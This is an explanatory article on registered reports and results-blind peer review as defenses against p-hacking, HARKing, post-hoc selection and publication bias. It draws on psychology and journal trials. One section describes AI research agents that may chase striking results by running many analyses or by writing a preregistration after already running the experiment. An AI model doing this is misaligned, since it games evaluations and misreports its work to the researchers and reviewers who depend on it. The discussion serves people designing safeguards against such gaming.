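# Registered reports and results-blind review as defenses against outcome-driven research gaming

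## Why it matters whether a study is judged before or after its results

A registered report is a scientific article that a journal reviews and accepts before its results exist. Reviewers see the question, the design and the planned analysis, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds. In results-blind review, the study may already be finished, but reviewers read the manuscript without its results. Usually, reviewers judge a paper (a "standard article") with its results in view. The rationale for both practices is that authors who gain nothing from a particular outcome have less reason to skew a study towards it. Researchers developed these practices for human authors, mostly in psychology and medicine, but AI systems that run experiments and write them up raise the same problem.

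### One study on its way to a journal

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment with 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Some listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles and the others to the instrumental piece "Kalimba". Everyone then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After a statistical adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was 20.1 years old on average and the other group 21.5, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect. By convention, researchers call anything below 0.05 statistically significant, so the result appeared to show that the song had made people almost a year and a half younger.

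The researchers knew that this was false. They wanted to show how easily real data and legitimate statistics can support an impossible claim, and their short report met the publishing standards of the time. They then printed the full version. The study had included 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato" by the children's group The Wiggles. The team had looked at the results after every ten or so participants, with no rule for when to stop. The questionnaire had contained ten further questions, including how old people felt and whether they would enjoy eating at a diner. The finding also depended entirely on the adjustment for father's age, without which the p-value was 0.33.

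Suppose this study had gone through ordinary review. Its outcome could have changed what readers eventually saw at several points.

One is the analysis. The team could adjust for father's age, or mother's age, or nothing, and could stop at 20 participants or go on. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result as if it were the only one. It needs no bad intent. Looking back on the episode, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology’s Renaissance*, admit to having p-hacked for years themselves, and describe it as what well-meaning people do while trying to make sense of untidy results. They cite a survey in which about 65% of psychologists admitted to having left a measure out of a report. (That is a share of people, and does not give the share of studies affected.)

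Researchers can also change their hypothesis to fit the results. The Beatles listeners reported feeling older than the others, but the difference was not significant. If that difference had been the significant one, an author could have written an introduction predicting that a song about old age makes people feel old, and no reviewer could have known that the prediction came after the result. Presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known."

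Leaving out "Hot Potato" is an example of post-hoc selection, which means choosing which run, method, metric or dataset to report after seeing how each performed. The term suits computing better than "p-hacking" because post-hoc selection does not require a significance test. Someone who trains the same program ten times and reports the best score has selected post hoc, even if the paper contains no p-values.

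Finally, results can influence whether a study is submitted and accepted. If nothing had reached significance, the authors might have dropped the project. Simmons and colleagues judged that the full account, with its 34 students and p-value of 0.33, would have been "all but impossible to publish". Publication bias is the higher chance that a study is submitted or published when its result is positive, meaning that the authors report it as supporting the hypothesis they tested.

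Researchers dispute how much damage each of these does. The traditional account blames publication bias, in which successful studies are published and failed ones stay in the file drawer. Nelson and colleagues think this is mostly wrong. Most published psychology experiments had too few participants to detect the effects being tested, yet nearly all of them reported success. The file drawer could explain that only if researchers gave up after one failed analysis. After the work of running a study, people usually try another analysis, such as removing outliers or looking at a subgroup. On this view, the file drawer holds far more failed analyses of published studies than failed studies.

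Nelson and colleagues support this with a calculation. Suppose a researcher needs four experiments with significant results in the predicted direction for an article about an effect that does not exist. Without p-hacking, one study in 40 will produce such a result (5% are significant, and half of those are in the predicted direction), so the article takes 160 studies on average. With the amount of p-hacking they simulated, it takes 13. Nobody has counted the unpublished studies, so the argument rests on plausibility, but it is hard to see how anyone would run 160 studies. If the argument is right, journals' willingness to publish negative results will not by itself solve most of the problem.

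### What repeated testing does

Take a test of an effect that does not exist, at the 5% level. It gives a false positive with probability 0.05 and correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests of this kind, all of them find nothing with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one positive result is therefore

1 − 0.95^*k*

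For 20 tests, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so the chance of at least one positive result is 64%. For 200 tests, 0.95^200 is about 0.000035, so fewer than four in 100,000 such searches would produce no positive results. The average search would produce ten to choose from.

A stricter significance threshold only partly solves the problem. In 200 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.01 is 87%, and the chance that one falls below 0.001 is still 18%. A reader who sees a p-value of 0.008 in a paper cannot tell whether it came from the only test or was the lowest of 200.

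Analyses of the same dataset are rarely independent. Two versions of a test that differ only in how they treat outliers will usually agree, so each extra version adds less than the formula implies. Simmons and colleagues therefore simulated 15,000 studies of effects that did not exist and applied ordinary kinds of flexibility to them. Testing two correlated outcomes and their average gave a significant result 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. Adding ten participants per group if the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to use gender in the analysis gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four gave 61%, about the same as 18 independent tests.

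The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00025, and the overall chance of a false positive falls back to about 5%. Simmons and colleagues considered this correction and rejected it, because nobody can say how many choices went into a typical finding, and because the rule for counting them would give researchers another thing to adjust.

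### Committing before the results

In 2011 they proposed that researchers should disclose every measure and condition, explain how the sample size was decided, and report results with and without any data exclusions or adjustments. By 2018 Nelson and colleagues regarded such disclosure as the bare minimum and preregistration as the solution. Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and analyses in a dated document before collecting or seeing the data. No one has to review the document. On AsPredicted, a preregistration website, an author answers eight short questions and receives a time-stamped, one-page record.

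The record separates confirmatory analysis, which the researcher fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory analysis, which the researcher chose in light of the data. A p-value keeps its usual meaning only in confirmatory analysis. Some psychologists worried that this separation would stifle discovery, since many findings start as a surprise in the data. Nelson and colleagues reply that preregistered authors may still explore freely, as long as they label the result as exploratory. That seems right about the rule itself, but it assumes that editors will take a labelled exploration as seriously as they used to take an unlabelled one.

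Preregistration doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a paper for a dull result. Results-blind review addresses that decision but not the authors' earlier conduct. They may have tried 50 analyses before they removed the results section. A registered report combines an early plan with an early decision. Reviewers assess the plan before the study (Stage 1) and the completed article after it (Stage 2). Between the two stages, the authors hold an in-principle acceptance, the journal's promise to publish whatever the results if they follow the plan and the study meets the quality checks.

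Bishop (2021), in slides on registered reports, similarly matches problems to parts of the format. The up-front analysis plan addresses p-hacking, the up-front hypotheses address HARKing, and the early decision addresses publication bias. Her fourth problem is low statistical power, meaning too few observations to detect a real effect, which journals address by requiring larger samples. The table below replaces low power with post-hoc selection and adds the two other practices.

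| Problem | Preregistration | Results-blind review | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-hacking | Visible to anyone who compares the article with the plan | Open: the authors may know the results | Closed for planned analyses, provided Stage 2 reviewers check them |
| HARKing | Visible from the dated hypotheses | Open | Closed for planned hypotheses |
| Publication bias | Open at the journal; a public record at least shows that the study existed | Closed at the journal; authors can still hold a study back | Closed at the journal; authors can still withdraw |
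| Post-hoc selection | Visible for the choices that the plan fixes | Open | Closed for the choices that the plan fixes; trial runs before the plan remain possible |

Preregistration can expose p-hacking but does not prevent it. It works only if somebody compares the plan with the article, and a vague plan leaves little to compare. AsPredicted also lets authors keep a registration private until they choose to release it, so a determined author could file several plans and release the one that worked.

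### From trial registries to journals

*Registered reports* (Wiseman et al., 2019) traces the first study registries to the 1960s, when doctors used them to recruit patients for clinical trials. From the mid-1980s, medical researchers began building registries to counter the non-publication of null results, and in 2005 the leading medical journals made registration a condition of publishing a trial. The paper also cites a comparison by Kaplan and Irvin of studies that tested drugs and dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease. Of the studies published before a registration requirement came in in 2000, 57% reported a significant effect, compared with 8% of those published afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes around 2000, but the drop is very large.

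Acceptance on the design alone began in parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of the subject at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write their paper without the data and start the study only after an editor had promised to publish it. The *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which he founded with Sybo Schouten, adopted this as policy in 1976 and published such papers alongside ordinary ones for about 17 years. The scheme was looser than today's. It had a single round of review, and as far as Wiseman et al. could establish, nobody kept the submitted plans, so no one can check whether researchers followed them. Mainstream psychologists took no notice at first. They came to accept the idea after 2011, when a leading journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show people responding to future events, and critics pointed out that his methods were not unusual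 for the field.

Chris Chambers proposed the modern format at the neuroscience and psychology journal *Cortex* in 2012, and the journal launched it in 2013. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page now lists over 300 journals, including those that offered the format for a single special issue. This figure doesn't show how many authors use the option. *Nature* had limited the format to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, but opened it to every field the journal covers in June 2026, according to its publisher's press release, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026). The new scope includes large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods, which often have no hypothesis to confirm.

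### Why the question has reached automated research

An automated research pipeline is a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, analyses them and writes up the findings with little human help. If its developers reward striking results in training, the agents have the same incentive as human authors to produce them. Even without such training, an operator can select for striking results by generating 50 papers and submitting the most impressive one.

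The biggest difference between a person and an agent is the effort each attempt takes. A person who needs half an hour for each new variant of an analysis would spend 100 hours on 200 variants, and would probably get bored or embarrassed well before the end. An agent that runs one a minute finishes in three hours and twenty minutes. Boredom and labour costs kept the *k* in the formula small, although they were never official safeguards.

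Software can log every analysis it runs, so anyone with the complete log can count the tests, which Simmons and colleagues thought nobody could do for a human author. But registered reports rely partly on data collection being slow. A psychologist who has yet to recruit 300 participants does not know the answer when the plan goes to reviewers, but an agent whose experiment takes ten minutes on a computer can run it first and write the plan afterwards.

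## How a registered report is reviewed, step by step

Journals that offer registered reports write their own rules, but the steps are much the same everywhere. Some of the most detailed public rules come from Peer Community In (PCI) Registered Reports, a free platform that Chris Chambers and others founded to review such studies independently of any one journal.

In a hypothetical study, a psychologist plans to test her belief that exercise helps people learn. One group will walk briskly on a treadmill for 20 minutes while another group sits. Everyone will then study 40 words and recall as many as possible. She very much hopes the walkers will recall more.

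### What the plan contains

A Stage 1 submission resembles the first half of a paper, with an introduction, methods and an analysis plan. For studies that test hypotheses, PCI Registered Reports also requires a table that links each question to a hypothesis, a sampling plan, a test and an interpretation of every possible outcome. The psychologist's plan might look like this, with a column added for what she gives up by following it.

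| Part of the plan | What she writes | What she can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Walkers recall more words than sitters | Claim afterwards that she had predicted something else |
| Sample | 266 people, 133 per group, after exclusions | Stop at a lucky moment, or add people after a near miss |
| Exclusions | Anyone who writes the words down while studying them | Drop low-scoring walkers as "inattentive" |
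| Test | A two-sided t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) on the number of words recalled, with a threshold of 0.05 | Switch to a one-sided test, adjust for age, or count only the long words |
| Interpretation | A significant advantage for walkers supports the hypothesis. If there is no significant difference and the 90% confidence interval lies within 2.4 words of zero, any effect is too small to matter. Any other non-significant result is inconclusive | Describe a null result as "promising" |

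(A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.)

PCI Registered Reports also accepts studies without a hypothesis, including qualitative research and studies that only set out to measure something. Authors may include pilot studies, but the new study must be able to answer the research question by itself. When authors can't foresee every analytical choice, they may instead propose that a blinded analyst make those choices. In a study of walking, for example, the analyst wouldn't know which participants walked.

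### How reviewers judge the plan

An editor first screens the submission and sends it to specialist reviewers if it looks close to good enough. At PCI Registered Reports, reviewers ask whether the question is scientifically valid, whether any hypotheses are coherent and plausible, and whether the methods are sound and feasible. The plan must also be detailed enough to let someone else repeat the study and to leave the authors no undisclosed flexibility. Reviewers also look for quality checks that will show whether the experiment worked.

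PCI Registered Reports doesn't judge submissions on importance or novelty, but some journals do. Foster, Karlan and colleagues, in *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, advise authors to make a strong case that their question matters whatever the answer. Judging importance gives reviewers more discretion. In an editorial supported by the Center for Open Science, Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens (2014) describe a journal issue made up entirely of preregistered replications. Some reviewers called a proposed replication unimportant because insiders like them already knew the original result was shaky, even though nobody had published this.

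Many proposals do not pass Stage 1. Nosek and Lakens received 36 short proposals, invited 24 full ones and accepted 14. Foster and colleagues had accepted five of the first 30 proposals they decided on and rejected the rest. Authors whose proposals are accepted usually have to revise them first. In Cardiff University's *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, an online survey, 30 of 36 authors at PCI Registered Reports reported at least two rounds of Stage 1 review.

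### Choosing the sample size

Suppose the psychologist originally proposed 102 participants. An earlier published study had found an advantage of 3.9 words for walkers. If the true difference is that large, 102 participants would give her 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result.

A reviewer objects, because publication bias makes published effects look larger than they are. PCI Registered Reports tells authors to base the calculation on the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect. The psychologist decides that a difference below 2.4 words would not interest anyone. Individual scores typically vary with a standard deviation of 6 words, so 2.4 words is an effect of *d* = 0.4 standard deviations. For 90% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

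2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / *d*²

which gives about 131. A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 133, or 266 in total. With 102 people, she would have detected a 2.4-word effect only about half the time.

She could also have used a Bayesian stopping rule. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so a factor of 10 in favour of walking means the data are ten times as probable if walking helps as if it does nothing. She might keep recruiting until the factor reached 10 in either direction. She can check the data repeatedly under this rule because she has committed to stop for strong evidence against her hypothesis as well as for it. PCI Registered Reports requires authors who use such a rule to specify which effect sizes their theory predicts, since the Bayes factor depends on them, and to set a maximum sample in case the evidence never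 becomes strong.

### Why the plan needs quality checks

If walkers and sitters recall equally many words, walking may have no effect, the words may have been so easy that everyone remembered nearly all of them, or the walkers may have walked too slowly. A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so a journal that has promised to publish null results needs a way to tell which ones are informative.

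The psychologist therefore adds three checks. The walkers' heart rate must rise by at least 20 beats per minute on average. Average recall must lie between 8 and 32 of the 40 words. Half of the words appear twice in the list, and participants must recall more of these than of the words that appear once. Repetition is known to help memory, so if the test misses its effect, the psychologist cannot trust it to detect the effect of walking. Researchers call this kind of check a positive control. PCI Registered Reports gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the study had found none, finding none on another planet would have meant little.

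These checks must be outcome-neutral: the author chooses them before knowing the results, and they don't depend on whether the main hypothesis is true. If the psychologist had proposed "walkers concentrate better than sitters" as a check, she could have dismissed the experiment as faulty whenever walking had no effect.

### From in-principle acceptance to data collection

When the editor is satisfied, the psychologist receives her in-principle acceptance. PCI Registered Reports then registers the approved manuscript, unchanged, on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. She can keep it private for up to four years, but it becomes public when she submits the finished article. She and the editor also agree on a deadline. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) typically suggests one year for running the study.

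She can still withdraw, but PCI Registered Reports will then publish the plan along with her stated reason. If she misses the deadline by six months and stops answering messages, the platform treats the study as withdrawn. Authors who registered three experiments can't drop the one that failed and publish the other two. They have to withdraw the whole paper, though there is an exception for large programmes planned as several articles from the start. The public record of a withdrawn study includes the plan and an explanation, but not necessarily the data or the result.

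Suppose the treadmill breaks after 90 participants and the laboratory only has a different model. The psychologist must consult the editor before she finishes collecting data. The editor approves the change because a new treadmill creates little opportunity for selective reporting, and she reports the change in the article. To replace the word list with a different memory test, she would have to go back to Stage 1.

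Other venues are more lenient. Foster and colleagues expect to allow more flexibility in development economics, because a field experiment can be upset when the government changes or participants migrate, but they ask for full disclosure in return. Editors do sometimes enforce the plan. Two of the replications that Nosek and Lakens handled had far smaller samples than registered, and the editors required the authors to collect more data before accepting the papers.

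### What reviewers can still reject at Stage 2

The psychologist tests 274 people and excludes eight who wrote the words down. Her checks succeed. Walkers' heart rates rose by 38 beats per minute, and participants recalled an average of 12.4 of the 20 repeated words and 8.7 of the other 20. Walkers recalled an average of 21.3 words and sitters 20.9, a difference of 0.4 words (p = 0.59, 90% confidence interval −0.8 to 1.6). Under her own table, she concludes that any effect of walking is too small to matter.

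(Under the Bayesian rule she would not have finished. If she had assumed that walking probably helps by a few words at most, these data would give a Bayes factor of only about 2 in favour of no effect, and she would have had to keep recruiting.)

Her Stage 2 manuscript contains the approved introduction and methods, with the results and a discussion added. At PCI Registered Reports, the remaining grounds for rejection are:

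- The data failed a crucial quality check, so they cannot answer the question.
- The authors changed the hypotheses or the rationale. They may only correct errors and change the tense, with every edit visible, and any newly published literature has to go into the discussion.
- The authors departed from the approved procedures without permission, or left out a registered analysis. They may omit one only if they, the reviewers and the editor all agree that it was flawed.
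- The exploratory analyses are unsound.
- The conclusions go beyond the evidence, including in the abstract.

Reviewers can't reject her paper for a null, uninteresting or inconclusive result, and they aren't supposed to reopen debate about the design. Nosek and Lakens point out that people who dislike a result easily find fault with the method, a habit they call CARKing, for "critiquing after the results are known". A reviewer who thinks 20 minutes of walking is too short should have said so at Stage 1.

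The psychologist, still hoping for a positive result, now splits her data by age, sex and time of day. Among the 98 people she tested in the morning, walkers recalled 2.9 more words than sitters, with a p-value of 0.02. She may report this under a separate heading for exploratory analyses, with a warning. But she has looked at six subgroups, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. She cannot base her conclusions on the morning group or add an unreviewed experiment to support the finding, but she can propose a second experiment, as a new Stage 1 plan attached to the same article, to test whether walking really helps in the morning.

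Cardiff University asked 13 authors at PCI Registered Reports and 12 at the journal *Royal Society Open Science* whether their main results had influenced the Stage 2 assessment. One author at each thought they had, to a minor extent. Twelve of the 25 said that reviewers or editors had re-evaluated parts of the approved plan, in all but one case to a minor extent. The samples are small, and the authors were volunteers whose papers had all been accepted. The data therefore lack the most useful accounts, which would come from authors whose papers were rejected because of a null result.

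### When the data already exist

Researchers who analyse hospital records or old surveys may already know something about the results when they write the plan. Some journals don't accept such studies. PCI Registered Reports does, but it grades each study's safeguards against prior knowledge and prints the grade next to the abstract.

| Level of bias control | What the authors know |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
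| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove that they have not accessed them |
| 4 | The authors certify that they have not accessed the data, but cannot prove it |
| 3 | The authors have access, but certify that they have not looked at the data |
| 2 | The authors have looked at some of the data, but certify that they have not seen the key variables |
| 1 | The authors may have seen the key variables, but certify that they have not run the planned analyses |

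The platform refuses any study whose authors already know the outcome of the planned analyses. At Levels 1 and 2, it usually requires extra safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold, a blinded analyst, or a multiverse analysis, in which authors run and report every reasonable version of an analysis. If a study combines several datasets, the lowest level among them applies to the whole article. Authors may start collecting data before acceptance, but their study then drops from Level 6 to Level 3 or below.

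At Level 4 and below, editors have to rely on the authors' word. Some journals accept this openly. *Evidence-Based Toxicology*, for example, asks authors in *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions* to declare how much of the data they have seen and analysed. I would be wary of grouping Level 1 and Level 6 studies together when judging whether the format works.

### How long it takes, and who pays

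The psychologist can't test anyone until Stage 1 is over. *Editorial Perspective*, an article on registered reports in mental health research, puts the usual wait at several months, which is a serious problem for someone on a one-year contract.

The best measured figures come from Foster and colleagues, whose first 30 Stage 1 decisions took 70 days on average, compared with 77 days for standard full-length articles at the same journal in 2018. That average mostly reflects rejections, which took 57 days. The five accepted proposals took 136 days, including authors' revision time. Another 16 proposals were still under review, so the true averages may be higher.

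PCI Registered Reports tells authors to expect the first round of review to take four to eight weeks, and offers scheduled review to shorten it. The author sends in a one-page summary. An editor who approves the summary books reviewers for a particular week at least six weeks away, and the author writes the full manuscript in the meantime. The reviewers read the manuscript during the booked week. Scheduling does not shorten later rounds.

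The platform can also save time at publication. Once it has recommended the finished article, the author can submit it to any "PCI RR-friendly" journal, all of which have agreed to accept such articles without further scientific review. Some of these journals set extra conditions, such as a minimum power or a minimum level of bias control, so it helps to check them before Stage 1. Authors can also leave the article on a preprint server instead of publishing it in a journal.

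The process also takes reviewers' time, since they may have to read the study at both stages. Of 20 Stage 1 reviewers who answered the Cardiff University survey, 18 spent several hours on their review and two spent several days. But 17 of the 20 were current or former staff of the platform, and 15 had reviewed at least ten registered reports, so a newcomer might well need longer.

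## Reviewing finished studies with the results hidden

A researcher who has finished her study and knows the outcome can't submit it as a registered report, but she can submit it for results-blind review, in which the journal makes its first decision without seeing what she found. Unlike a registered report, this doesn't require researchers to wait for reviewers before starting work, but it is a weaker defense against gaming because the author may know the results.

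### How far results sway reviewers

In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues tested reviewers with a fabricated manuscript, an experiment the European Association of Science Editors summarized in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They wrote two versions of a report on a well-designed clinical trial, one with a positive main finding and the other with no difference. The methods sections were identical, and the team planted errors in the manuscript. Two orthopaedic journals randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one version or the other, and 210 returned a review.

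Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the null version. Reviewers of the null version also found about twice as many of the planted errors (0.85 on average, against 0.41) and gave the methods a lower score (7.53, against 8.24). The difference in errors found is perhaps more worrying, since a positive finding seems to have made reviewers less careful. However, the study used only one manuscript in one medical specialty.

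The psychologist Michael Mahoney had run a similar experiment in 1977. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) reports that referees rated the positive version of his manuscript nearly twice as highly as the negative one. *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira* describes the 75 reviewers as biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. If so, reviewers may dislike results that contradict their views more than they dislike null results, but hiding the results would help with either bias.

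Evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive studies as for negative ones, after adjustment for quality and other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are consistent with no bias and with odds nearly twice as high. Editors read several reviews before they decide and may correct for some of the reviewers' enthusiasm.

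Reviewers have a respectable reason to treat null results more harshly, since a small sample or a noisy measure can hide a real effect. If the result is significant, the authors can say they found the effect despite these limitations. Button and colleagues object that this reasoning fails when many studies are considered together. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and each study has 20% power. They will get 40 significant results from the true hypotheses and another 40 from the false ones (5% of 800). Half of their significant results are wrong, although a reviewer who sees only one of them may think the chance of error is 5%. Low power can be spotted from the methods section, and a reviewer who has to decide before seeing the results can't use a significant finding to excuse it.

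Reviewers who see the results can also cause selective reporting. In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) mention that a prominent journal had recently invited one of them to revise a paper, with encouragement to drop the null results.

### What the journal hides, and for how long

The journal *BMC Psychology* ran a trial of results-blind review from 2016 to 2020. Authors submitted a manuscript that was complete except for the results and any discussion of them. Reviewers then recommended whether to accept it in principle, based on its rationale and methods. If the editors accepted it, the same reviewers read the full version. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review vs Standard Peer Review* (Button, Clark and colleagues) states that the journal could reverse its decision only if the results and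 discussion departed unjustifiably from the stated aims and methods. Authors could still make minor revisions.

*Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) reports on Dagstuhl Seminar 23031, a meeting of researchers who work on search engines, recommender systems and language processing. A working group there recommended that an established conference or journal in the field try results-blind review, because reviewers tend to reject papers that offer insight but no gain in performance. Under its proposal, authors remove the results section and every mention of the results in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, in a way that can't be technically reversed. They submit the blinded and full versions together, so they can't quietly redo the analysis between the two rounds of review. The group also suggested extra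 space for methods, since reviewers who can't see the results need to know exactly what the authors did.

The group's second round leaves the decision more open than the one at *BMC Psychology*, since reviewers make a second recommendation and the programme committee votes again. The group advised organizers to take special care when setting the criteria for changing an acceptance to a rejection. If the committee can reject a paper because its results are "unconvincing", hiding the results in the first round only delays the bias until the second.

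Bauer and colleagues compare results-blind review with two formats in which reviewers see a protocol, a detailed plan of the study, before data collection. They use "registered report" only for studies whose protocol the journal publishes as soon as the protocol is accepted. In the usual, wider sense, both formats on the right of this table are registered reports.

| | Results-blind review | Preregistered article | Registered report (narrow sense) |
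|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers assess the protocol before data collection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers assess a paper with its results hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Authors preregister the protocol | Optional | Yes, in a repository | No |
| The journal publishes the protocol separately | No | No | Yes |
| Reviewers see the full paper after acceptance in principle | Yes | Yes, with a focus on the results | Yes |
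| Example | *BMC Psychology* | *PLOS Biology* | *PLOS ONE* |

The most important difference between registered reports and results-blind review of finished studies is when the review happens. If reviewers find a flaw in a registered report's protocol, the authors can fix it before they collect any data. Once a study is finished, the authors may be able to repair the analysis, but they can't change the sample or the measurements.

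### What happened when journals tried it

Four journals have published accounts of reviewing without results, but only *BMC Psychology* devoted its trial to finished studies. Two of the others reviewed only plans, and one reviewed both. The other three accounts can still show how reviewers cope without results, but they provide little evidence about authors who already know their results.

*Comparative Political Studies* invited both plans and finished papers for a special issue. The editors, Findley and colleagues, received 19 submissions, nine of them for studies not yet carried out. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight papers without review and accepted three of the other ten. Two of the successful teams collected their data after acceptance. The third had its data but had not analysed them. So none of the three teams knew their results when they submitted. One of the three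 studies, an experiment on images of authoritarian rulers in the United Arab Emirates, found no effect, and its authors told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that they were relieved that publication was guaranteed.

Reviewers declined 37% of the 43 invitations, compared with 47% at the journal generally. The editors thought that the reviews were better than usual and paid more attention to theory and local context. But reviewers kept asking whether a null finding would advance the debate, and they concluded that it would not for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones. Some found the theory implausible to begin with. Others thought that a simpler explanation would do, or that the experiment was too far removed from the theory to test it.

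The editors of the special issue also sought qualitative studies but received none. An ethnographer may develop her hypothesis from the material itself, so removing that material leaves little for a reviewer to assess. Jacobs (2019) similarly notes that research on publication bias and its remedies has covered a limited range of methods.

Ansell and Samuels (2016), the journal's permanent editors, added a cautionary note, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research*, to the issue. They told The Monkey Cage that reviewers normally ask authors to clarify or extend their analyses, and that without results, editors have to do this work after the decision. They also doubted that null results were a good use of journal space and said they were unlikely to repeat the experiment.

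*BMC Psychology* planned the strongest test of results-free review. Its publisher, BioMed Central, announced that the first ten authors to opt in would form a pilot, after which the journal would randomly assign willing authors to results-free or ordinary review. Random assignment would have separated the effect of the format from the kind of author it attracts. Early on, Button and colleagues reported opt-ins for 14 of the first 50 submissions. First decisions on these took 46 days on average, against 82 for standard submissions, but only six had received one. The journal has since closed the trial and gone back to reviewing every paper with the results visible. Its summary of the trial gives no comparison of positive and null results under the two kinds of review.

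The *Journal of Accounting Research* used proposals for its 2017 conference. Authors had to gather at least some new data, which, according to the journal, let them credibly say that they did not know the results. *No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) reports that the journal received 71 proposals and accepted eight after at least two rounds of revision. The finished papers had more ambitious data collection and weaker results than usual. Several could have looked stronger if the authors had chosen which hypotheses and subsamples to highlight.

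Authors found it hard to plan in such detail, and reviewers missed being able to see, in hindsight, which analyses had worked. Bloomfield and colleagues also thought that most of the papers could have been more thorough and focused. Authors have little reason to keep improving a paper once the journal has accepted it. In the blog post *No System is Perfect*, Gelman (2018) quotes the Bloomfield team's conclusion that registration is a useful complement to ordinary review but unlikely to be an adequate replacement. The journal kept using the format, but only occasionally. Its *Request for Registered Reports* (2023) invites proposals every three years and adds an early conference where authors can get feedback.

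The *Journal of Development Economics* made its version permanent after a pilot that began in 2018. It takes only projects whose authors have not yet collected or accessed the data. Foster and colleagues report that referees often found proposals hard to judge without a full set of results tables, which they call almost "a crutch". The journal accepted about 17% of proposals, compared with 6–8% of ordinary submissions, but the gap may reflect differences in who used the format rather than more lenient review. Nearly all of the 12 authors the organizers interviewed said the process had improved their project, a benefit that reviewers of a finished study can't offer to the same extent.

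### What authors can do before they submit

Results-blind review stops reviewers and editors from selecting papers by outcome, as long as the second round of review can't overturn an acceptance because of the results. But the authors may already have done some selecting by outcome before submitting.

Suppose the psychologist with the treadmills had run her study without a registered report and found the same advantage for walkers in the morning subgroup. She writes an introduction about exercise and the body clock, describes 98 morning participants and a single t-test, and removes the results. Reviewers see a clear hypothesis and a suitable test, but they don't learn that the study had 168 other participants.

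Reviewers might still object that 98 people give the researcher only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 words. The format therefore discourages searches that end in a small subgroup, but it doesn't stop her from trying five memory measures on all 266 people and keeping the best one.

Findley and colleagues found that reviewers were quick to reject papers with a long list of hypotheses, one of which was bound to succeed. This screening works when authors don't yet know which hypothesis will succeed, but an author with a finished study can leave out the others. Ansell and Samuels similarly objected that authors can rewrite the design in light of the findings and then withhold them. Requiring a preregistration filed before data collection would help, but authors can file several plans, so the journal would have to accept only public registrations and check for others by the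 same author.

Reviewers may also guess the result. An author who knows her hypothesis succeeded will probably write a more confident introduction than one who knows it failed. Some reviewers for *Comparative Political Studies* refused to believe the submissions were free of results. In fields where researchers circulate working papers, reviewers may have already read the results, so the journal asked anyone submitting a finished study to document that it had not circulated. Editors could easily measure the problem by asking reviewers to guess the outcome before the second round.

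When results-blind review is optional, the choice of track can reveal the result. Bauer and colleagues worry that authors with successful experiments will stick to the ordinary track, which would make results-blind review seem meant for failed ones. Reviewers would then have good reason to assume a null result. The Dagstuhl group proposes making the track prestigious, but a journal could also hide the results of every paper it reviews.

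Hiding the results from reviewers does not help if researchers never submit the paper. Button and colleagues cite a study of 221 social science experiments, which found that researchers were much more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they believed it had little chance of publication. Results-blind review might persuade those 15 to write up their results, but the other 11 did not give that reason. A journal that reviews only finished papers has no record of their studies.

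## Comparing positive-result rates in registered reports and standard articles

If registered reports remove the reward for positive results, authors should report fewer positive results in them than in standard articles. Researchers have compared the two formats in psychology, sport science and parapsychology, and all found fewer positive results in registered reports. The size of the difference depends on which articles they compared and what they counted as positive.

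### The first counts in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens published the best-known comparison, *An Excess of Positive Results*, in 2021. They used the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018. For standard articles, they searched 633 journals for the phrase "test* the hypothes*", where the asterisks stand for any ending, and drew a random sample of 152 articles. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each article and counted partial support as a positive result.

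44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis. These percentages imply counts of 31 of 71 and 146 of 152, which give 95% confidence intervals of about 32–56% and 92–99%. The difference is 52 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 40–64 points.

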